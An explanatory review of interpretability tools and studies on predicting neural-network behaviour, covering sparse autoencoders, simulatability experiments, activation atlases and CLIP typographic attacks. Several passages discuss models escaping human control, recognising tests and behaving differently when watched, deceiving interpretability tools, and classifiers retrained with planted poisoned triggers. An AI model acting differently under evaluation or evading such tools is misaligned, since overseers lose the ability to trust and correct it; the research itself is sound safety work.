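# Transparency tools for predicting how an AI model will behave without testing it

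## What it means to predict a model from its internals

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. They use methods called transparency tools to examine a network's weights (the numbers set by training) or the numbers it computes while running, and to infer something about what information it holds or how it reaches its outputs. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that early work, from roughly 2014 to 2020, dealt mostly with image classifiers. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, then applied the same approach to language models.

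A transparency tool can produce interesting pictures without being useful. One demanding test is whether it lets someone predict what a model will do. By the definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better.

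### Where testing runs out

The obvious way to learn what a model does in a situation is to put it there and watch. This can reveal a lot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that researchers can run an AI on a vast range of safe inputs, at computer speed, changing one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a human. People also trust one another on behavioural evidence alone. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance.

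Developers cannot stage every situation, however. Carlsmith worries most about the moment when a model first has a real opportunity to escape human control. A test that offered the model this opportunity could itself cause the accident. Developers therefore have to infer how the model will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, and they cannot try again if they are wrong. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Other situations are harmless but impossible to create, such as a world in which someone really has cured cancer. Tasks that take many months allow only a handful of trials. Safe tests also become scarcer as models improve, since a model that is good enough at hacking has a dangerous option on almost any computer.

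Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million. Ten thousand test conversations then have about a 1% chance of including at least one failure. If none of them do, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Yet at a hundred million conversations a day, the model would misbehave about a hundred times daily.

A test also shows little if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can tell test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Asking the model about its intentions does not solve this problem. Amodei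 compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may teach you something but you would not rely on them.

Looking up a model's motivations directly, an ability sometimes called "read access", is appealing because it would narrow the gap between the situations developers can test and the ones they care about. They would know the model's motivations in both, but would still have to work out how the model would act on them. Knowing that a colleague is ambitious, for example, does not tell you whether she will take a job in another city. Carlsmith also doubts how much read access is possible. Exhaustive interpretability may be too hard in practice, and very capable systems may use concepts that people cannot follow or perform computations that cannot be described more briefly.

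### Inside a network

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. For each piece of input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which it computes from the previous layer's output. When a language model processes the word "Dallas", for example, each layer typically produces several thousand numbers for that word. Researchers can trace how layers build on each other in image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) shows how a network combines curve detectors into a circle detector.

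Most language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One well-known kind is active when a name is repeated. If "Harry Potter" appears in a passage and "Harry" appears again later, the head copies information about the word that followed the first "Harry", which makes the model more likely to predict "Potter".

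A neuron is a single number in an activation. A few neurons stand for one thing, such as those in image models that respond to cars, but Amodei's colleagues found that most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. They explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. A feature is one such pattern, a direction in the space of possible activations that stands for a recognisable concept. For example, Anthropic found a feature for genres of music that express discontent.

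Features that work together form a circuit. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to "Austin".

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the standard form. Write *h* for an activation. An encoder *f* turns it into a list *z* = *f*(*h*), usually much longer than *h* but with nearly every entry at zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original,

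*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*,

where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and *b* is a constant offset. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

‖*h* − *b* − *Df*(*h*)‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*).

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy of the activation. Ω(*z*) penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. The activation for a sentence about San Francisco might be 4.1 times a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, plus 1.3 times a "fog" feature, plus a few dozen others out of millions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Amodei says that over 30 million features were found in that model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

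The formula does not reward a feature for having a meaning or for being something the model itself uses. A person or another language model labels the feature later by looking at the texts that activate it and proposing a description, which is a hypothesis. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, note that one concept may split across several features, or a specialised feature may take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that deception plays no part in the model's computation.

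To check a hypothesis, researchers intervene on the model by changing an activation, a feature or a weight, then observe the output. If the Dallas circuit is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". The autoencoder's copy of an activation is never perfect, so replacing the original with the copy would disturb the model even if no feature were edited. Researchers therefore usually add only the intended change to the original activation, *h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*), where *z*′ is the edited list of features.

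Steering is an intervention that pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge whatever the topic.

### What Chris Olah hoped for

Much of this programme goes back to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The main source for his case that it is valuable to safety is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) by Evan Hubinger, who warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Hubinger lists four uses, in Olah's order of importance.

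Auditing is at the top. Before releasing a model, developers examine what it has learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with auditing games, in which one researcher plants a fault and another has to find it. Hubinger says the method suits ordinary faults but is harder to apply to a model that actively works to deceive the tools.

Engineers who know why a model works could also improve it deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made from heaps of wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, whereas people who have seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

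Developers could also use transparency tools to train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their working. The risk is that the model learns to look good when examined with the tool, which would also make the tool unreliable for predicting what the model will do.

The last use is microscope AI, in which people train a model on data, examine what it has learned and make the decisions themselves instead of letting the model act in the world. Olah himself thought this approach was unlikely to be competitive.

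These uses require different kinds of prediction. An auditor has to forecast how a model will behave after release, and a designer has to forecast what a change will do. The user of a microscope mostly wants predictions about the world and may care little about how the model would behave if someone let it act.

All four rested on a bolder belief, that strong interpretability is possible. Olah pictured something like running a compiler backwards, turning a network into code that people can read. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel (the core of a computer operating system), but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most other methods of the time only approximated what a network did in particular cases. His evidence was that networks seem to learn meaningful features, and that better image models had cleaner ones. He expected this trend to hold up to about human-level performance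 and then reverse, as models began to use concepts that were still crisp but alien to people.

That is a long-term hope, and progress since then has been real but partial. Sharkey and colleagues judge that current methods fall well short of the understanding needed to prove non-trivial safety properties of large general systems. They think weaker claims may be possible. For example, if researchers could list all of a model's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably cannot help anyone make one, without knowing in detail how the rest of it works.

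### How to score a prediction

The usual measure is simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two forms of the test. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. For example, if a model rejects a loan applicant who earns £20,000 and the explanation gives low income as the reason, people might predict whether the model would accept the same applicant on £40,000.

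A high score alone proves little, because a predictor may do well with no explanation at all. When the predictor is itself a language model, it can often score well by solving the task on its own, a shortcut that Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The quantity of interest is therefore uplift, the gain over the same predictor without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write it as

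gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without,

and also divide it by the largest gain possible, 1 − accuracy without, so that strong and weak baselines can share a scale.

Suppose a predictor gets 62 of 100 questions right without explanations and 70 of another 100 right with them. The gain is 8 points, or 21% of the 38 points available. That sounds respectable. But the standard error of the difference is

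√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +21. The explanations may help a great deal, or they may do slight harm; the study shows nothing yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, it would need around 550 questions in each condition.

Using the same 100 questions with and without the explanations can reduce the standard error, because only the answers that change matter. If the explanations corrected eight answers and spoiled none, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce the eight-point gain. If they corrected twenty and spoiled twelve, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and luck could still explain the same gain. Real studies have errors of this size. In the text half of Hase and Bansal's experiment, which had roughly 180 to 320 responses per method, the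 95% intervals extended 9 to 13 points either side of the estimate.

Even a solid uplift doesn't show whether the tool's account is intelligible to people, yields correct predictions, or is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the output. An account can have one of these properties without the others. For example, Olah's kernel-sized program would be faithful, but few people could predict anything by reading it.

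*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two intelligible accounts fit all the data. A translation model was trained only on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish, and that neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. Both accounts predict the model's behavior perfectly on texts like those in training, but they make different predictions for a woman who is a doctor. Only the account in which the neuron detects doctors reveals a bias, because it predicts that the model will use the masculine form for her.

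Mayne and colleagues judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps predict the model's behavior. Successful predictions about unfamiliar inputs are good evidence of faithfulness, but defining faithfulness this way seems too hasty. Interventions on the model's internals are not conclusive on their own either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changes the model's answer as expected under the hypothesis, but through a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model, so the account of the mechanism is still wrong.

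Lee and colleagues propose a standard broader than any single score. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and when the data changes. Researchers found one feature for refusing requests in chat-format text, but it failed this requirement because it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Finally, the interpretation should be predictive in the scientific sense, meaning that researchers can use it to say beforehand what will happen under stated conditions. This differs from the machine-learning sense, in which a model "predicts" whenever it outputs a label.

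Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods against this standard, using judgement rather than measurement, and give none a clear yes for prediction. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one concept in a model's activations, pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which are built to route their decisions through concepts that experts have named, are falsifiable but fail on prediction. Attention maps fail on all three criteria.

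## People and language models asked to guess a model's answers

The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps people predict a model is to show them the explanation and count their correct guesses. Researchers did this with small classifiers before language models could explain themselves. Most of the explanations tested this way come from outside the network, either from a method that varies the input and records the output or from the model's own written account. Tools that read a network's internals have the same difficulty, because someone still has to use their results to make correct predictions.

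### Small classifiers

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then guessed its output for 16 or 32 new cases. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and guessed again on the same new cases. The network was wrong on half of the new cases, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, which used edited inputs, students also guessed before and after seeing explanations.

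The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one input and lists the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule, for example that a review containing "bittersweet" will almost always be classified as positive. The Prototype method uses a network that classifies by similarity and shows the known example closest to the new one. Decision Boundary lists small edits that would flip the output. Composite combines all four.

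Without explanations, students guessed correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 points (95% interval ±8.8), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). No other method had a clear effect. The Composite, which gave students the most information, added 0.3 points on census records and 3.8 on reviews. The two successes call for some caution because Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

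Hase and Bansal's examples suggest why explanations fail. In one, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to guess its output after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new sentence. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the output would stay the same. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 guesses were right. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that the explanations students rated highly led to better guesses.

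An alternative to explaining an opaque model is to use one simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments on this with 3,800 people. Participants saw the details of New York apartments and, in the first two experiments, guessed what price a model would predict before giving their own estimate. Some saw how the model worked and others did not, and the model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The simplest version was one line of arithmetic:

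price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

All versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed almost entirely in what they saw of the model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw this formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. The published test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', which is a large effect. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, by about 0.6 standard deviations. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar limit in a study of 1,000 people, whose accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run a model by hand rose.

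Predicting the model's answers did not help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants a made-up one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced at about $1.5 million. People who could see the model's workings corrected this overestimate less than people who could not, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with lower prices. The gap did not appear in a third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message pointed out the odd layout. The researchers suspect that people overlook the layout when they are busy with the model's coefficients.

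Yet the researchers had designed that apartment by reading the formula and inferring from the large coefficient on bathrooms where the model would go wrong. Seeing inside the model helped people who were looking for a failure, though it didn't help people who were only using the model. Auditors also look for failures, so the result is less discouraging for auditing than it first appears.

Image classifiers are too large to read as a formula, so they are commonly explained with heat maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to the output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six ways of making these maps with 1,150 online participants. People studied images with the classifier's output and a heat map, then guessed its output for new images without heat maps. Each person took part in only one condition, which avoids a weakness of before-and-after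 designs, where people may improve simply through practice. One control group saw maps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

In the first of three tasks, a classifier separated huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the classifier had misclassified half of the photographs used. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over three test sessions.

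| Task | No explanation | Unrelated map | Weakest method | Strongest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet errors | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 60.0 |

The 21-point gain on the huskies is the largest in any of these human studies. But GradCAM, the method that produced it, was the weakest on the ImageNet photographs, where no method helped. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. People can work out the rule if the pixels are all snow, but if they cover the dog's face, the classifier could be using its ears, its fur or a feature people have no name for. Colin and colleagues also found that the standard measures of a map's faithfulness did not predict whether it would help people, though measures of how hard the map was to read were better predictors.

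### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can describe their reasons in sentences, so readers don't have to interpret a heat map. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test of whether those sentences help people correctly predict the model's other answers. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

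In the test, the model first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then writes several related questions, ten for each explanation in the general-knowledge part of the study. People judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question, and the researchers drop the questions with no implied answer. Finally, the model answers the remaining questions. The score, called precision, is the share of its answers that match what people inferred.

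A model's explanation can be sensible and factually correct and still mislead readers about how the model will answer a related question. GPT-4 said that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not.

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations both had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Explanations that people found more accurate and coherent were no more precise, so training a model to write explanations people like may not improve precision. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues forced a model to defend an answer it had not chosen.

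The 80% figure has no baseline, because nobody made the same guesses without the explanations. It also excludes questions the explanations did not bear on, which were more than 40% of those the language models wrote for the general-knowledge task. An explanation could score well by covering very little, so Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the remaining questions were.

Mayne and colleagues made a comparison missing from earlier work, between guesses made with and without a model's explanation. They turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. They then made 7,000 pairs by matching each question with another that differed in at most two facts. The second question usually came from a real record, so that the altered case was plausible. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained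 their answers, and five language models then guessed each model's answer to the altered case under both conditions.

The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The average gain was 43% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

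Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations should allow for this instead of treating a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by asking two models the same questions many times. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement, while the explanations achieved 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall in that model, and for less in the other.

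The results in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) look less favourable. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to guess how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions to general-knowledge questions. With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Becoming much more confident but only slightly more accurate would be a problem for anyone responsible for overseeing a model.

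Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but it may be no improvement. If the roughly 700 guesses in each condition are treated as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points and a 95% interval from −3 to +7. That interval also includes the smaller gains Mayne and colleagues found, so the two studies conflict less than their headline numbers appear to.

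The questions probably explain part of the remaining difference. An explanation of a heart disease diagnosis tends to mention the patient's age, chest pain or blood pressure, and the altered case changes one or two such facts. But a follow-up question about general knowledge often depends on a fact the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To guess how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, you need to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

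The volunteers' comments fit this account. They did well when the follow-up question depended on a criterion the explanation had stated, but had to guess when the question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer.

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as guessers, while Hong and Roth also used human volunteers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped the language models far more than the volunteers, raising scores by about 15 points for the stronger guesser and 30 for the weaker, averaged over all the models and question types tested. Part of that gain may be an artefact. Without explanations, the weaker guesser scored 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance, probably because guessers could decline to answer and this counted as an error.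 If so, explanations could raise the score just by making a guesser more willing to answer.

### When a language model does the guessing

Language models have replaced people in these experiments mainly because people are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from people. The main experiment by Mayne and colleagues needed about 1.26 million responses, because it used 18 models, 7,000 pairs, five predictors and two conditions.

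Some early evidence also suggested that replacing people with a language model was harmless. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, people agreed with one another at 0.50, with GPT-4 at 0.49, and with GPT-3 at only 0.34. But the task was fairly well defined: judging whether an explanation implies an answer. When Hong and Roth asked for a prediction of what the model would answer, their language model matched people's guesses only about 60% of the time, on questions where two random guessers would match about half the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

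Poché and colleagues raised a more serious objection in September 2026. They tested three kinds of explanation for text classifiers: weights on individual words, written reasons, and lists of concepts that sparse autoencoders and similar methods extract from the classifier's activations. A language model read examples with explanations, then guessed the classifier's label for new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

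On several datasets the simulator scored above 70% with only a task description and the label names, without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so the simulator must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Texts that confuse a small classifier probably often confuse a larger model in the same way.

Adding explanations changed few of the guesses, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist concept with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor" and counted them as evidence against the label. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its guesses worse.

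Poché and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. The explanations produced small gains with three of the four simulators, so the simulators made some use of them. Gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not do the task as easily by itself. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. Stronger models might make better use of an explanation, but they might also predict better without one.

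Poché and colleagues show that hiding the names of the labels, an obvious remedy, creates a new shortcut. The simulator then has to choose between "Class 1" and "Class 2". They invented a deliberately useless explanation that only names the class the classifier chose. The simulator learns nothing from it about how the classifier works, but can learn that "Class 1" means surgeon. With hidden labels, this explanation beat every genuine concept-based method.

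The objection is most serious for raw scores, such as the 80% that Chen and colleagues reported, and less serious for uplift, which Mayne and colleagues measured. Uplift has a different weakness, because an explanation can also raise it by teaching the predictor about the task. A good account of the risk factors for heart disease will help anyone guess how any competent model would diagnose a patient, whether or not the model that wrote it used those factors.

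The experiment therefore needs a control in which the predictor receives an explanation from another source that is just as informative about the task. Mayne and colleagues ran this control by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For Claude 4.5 models, the models' own explanations achieved 30.2% of the possible improvement, and the borrowed ones achieved 28.0%. Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in every family. Models do seem to reveal something about themselves that an outsider could not supply, but explanations from another model provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. If predictors are wrong about 30% of the time without help, as the main results imply, self-knowledge adds roughly one correct guess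 in a hundred.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger share with a different task. GPT-5 mini guessed how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised its accuracy on Llama 3's answer to another question by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy on the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much. Short justifications that the models gave with their answers, without step-by-step reasoning, added only 3 to 4.5 points. A separate method altered the passage to find which parts had most influenced the answer. Telling GPT-5 mini the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, but telling it the most influential word added almost nothing.

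Poché and colleagues also recommend including more cases in which the model is wrong, choosing tasks that the predictor cannot easily do alone, using several predictors, and adding a useless explanation that leaks the labels, to see whether it outperforms the real ones. These precautions make it easier to detect an effect specific to the model, but it is the swap that isolates it. For a tool that reads activations, the equivalent would be to give the predictor a report on a different model that had produced the same output, written in the same style and at the same length. The tool deserves credit only for the accuracy that its own report adds beyond what the predictor achieves with the other model's report.

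## Image classifier mistakes predicted from pictures of features

The first clear cases of people predicting a network's mistakes by looking inside it, before seeing it make them, date from 2019 to 2021. The networks were image classifiers, small by today's standards. The predictions were specific, and anyone could test them by pasting one picture onto another. By 2023 researchers had begun to measure how well the approach works in general. Much of the field has now turned to language models.

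### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The predictions came from feature visualisation, a technique described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). A computer starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation of a chosen neuron. It adjusts all the pixels to raise that activation, then repeats the process many times. The result is a picture of something that strongly activates the neuron.

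Without constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise unlike anything in a real photograph. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns remain. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but make it harder to know how much of a picture comes from the network rather than the constraints.

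A picture generated from scratch can help separate what excites a neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it, which is harder with photographs because each contains many things. But a generated picture usually shows a single extreme case. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The neuron even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which no single picture would convey well.

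### A baseball on a whale

Networks mostly use neurons in combination, and there are far too many combinations to draw. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues drew the ones that occur in practice. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014. They recorded the activation at one layer, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, for one randomly chosen patch of each photograph. They then used an algorithm called UMAP to lay out the million activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Finally, they divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell.

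Finally, they drew a picture for each cell. If *v* is the cell's average and *h* is the activation that a candidate image produces, the computer looks for an image that maximises

(*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ,

where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and a larger *n* gives direction more weight. The researchers also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. They estimated how much an activation adds to the score *s* of a class as *h* · ∇*s*, which multiplies each number in the activation by the rate at which the score rises with it, then adds up the results. This is only an approximation in earlier layers, because later layers can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

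The atlas of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, beaches, lettering and people. To compare two classes, the researchers kept the activations that mattered to those classes and arranged them from left to right by which class they supported more strongly. In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one picture seemed to show both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The detector shown in that picture supported "baseball" more than any other class in the network's last layer.

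If the network uses one detector for both baseballs and sharks, a baseball should count as evidence of a shark. The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball bigger, the label changed to "baseball".

Two other comparisons gave similar predictions. The features that distinguished scuba divers from snorkels included something round, shiny and metallic, apparently because the network recognised air tanks with its detectors for steam locomotives. Adding a similar object to a photograph of a snorkel made the label "scuba diver" more likely. Noodles in a frying pan made "wok" more likely, but the effect was weaker. The noodle pictures had also been nearer the middle of the comparison, which suggests that an atlas might indicate the size of an effect as well as its direction. But the researchers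 made that connection only after seeing the result.

They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The label changed to the predicted one in about two out of five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tested patches of random noise, because covering part of a whale could change the label by itself. The atlas was therefore useful for identifying mistakes the network could make, but much less useful for predicting whether it would make them on a particular photograph.

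### Written words in CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images and text found on the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons near the end of the part of CLIP that processes images, using feature visualisation, photographs and images of English words. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Of 50 neurons they sampled, 76% had a clear interpretation.

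If the same neuron responds to a thing and to words associated with it, writing those words on a photograph of something else should change the label the classifier gives it. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement, shows a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels as a piggy bank when dollar signs are written over it.

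Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a word eight times, always in the same places, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text altered 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the text changed the top label to the target.

| Added text | Target label | How the researchers found it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
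| meow | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

The attacks came only partly from studying the neurons. Several, including one that made CLIP classify a meerkat as an iPod, were found by trying short class names. The general idea also came from elsewhere. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks once the team knew that it was using text to classify images. Studying the neurons led to particular strings, such as "meow" and the dollar signs, that a search through class names would have missed, though a person might have thought of "meow" without looking at any neurons.

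Reading neurons is also a poor way to find out what a model cannot do. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspects the information is spread across many neurons. An auditor who relied on a list of neurons would have wrongly predicted that CLIP couldn't do this.

Researchers have since automated the search for shared neurons. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) described each neuron with a short list of often unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They then mass-produced misleading images by including concepts that share a neuron with the wrong class. Text in an image can also still mislead CLIP. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) aims to defend the model by using probes to find the layers responsible.

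### Finding planted faults

We can't tell from successful examples how many mistakes a tool misses, because nobody has a full list of a network's mistakes. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting the mistakes themselves, much as in Olah's auditing games. They retrained an ImageNet classifier on data that included a few mislabeled images, until it had learned twelve faults, each linking a trigger to a wrong label.

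Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, which made the classifier label an image "bullfrog" wherever in the image it appeared. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

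The researchers then tried nine tools that create or select images to show what makes the classifier choose a given label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 for all nine together. For each fault, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for the style triggers. The best tools either used an image generator to make patches optimised to fool the classifier, or searched for natural photographs that produced similar activations. People scored highest when they saw the output of all nine tools, but the lead over the best single tool could have been due to chance.

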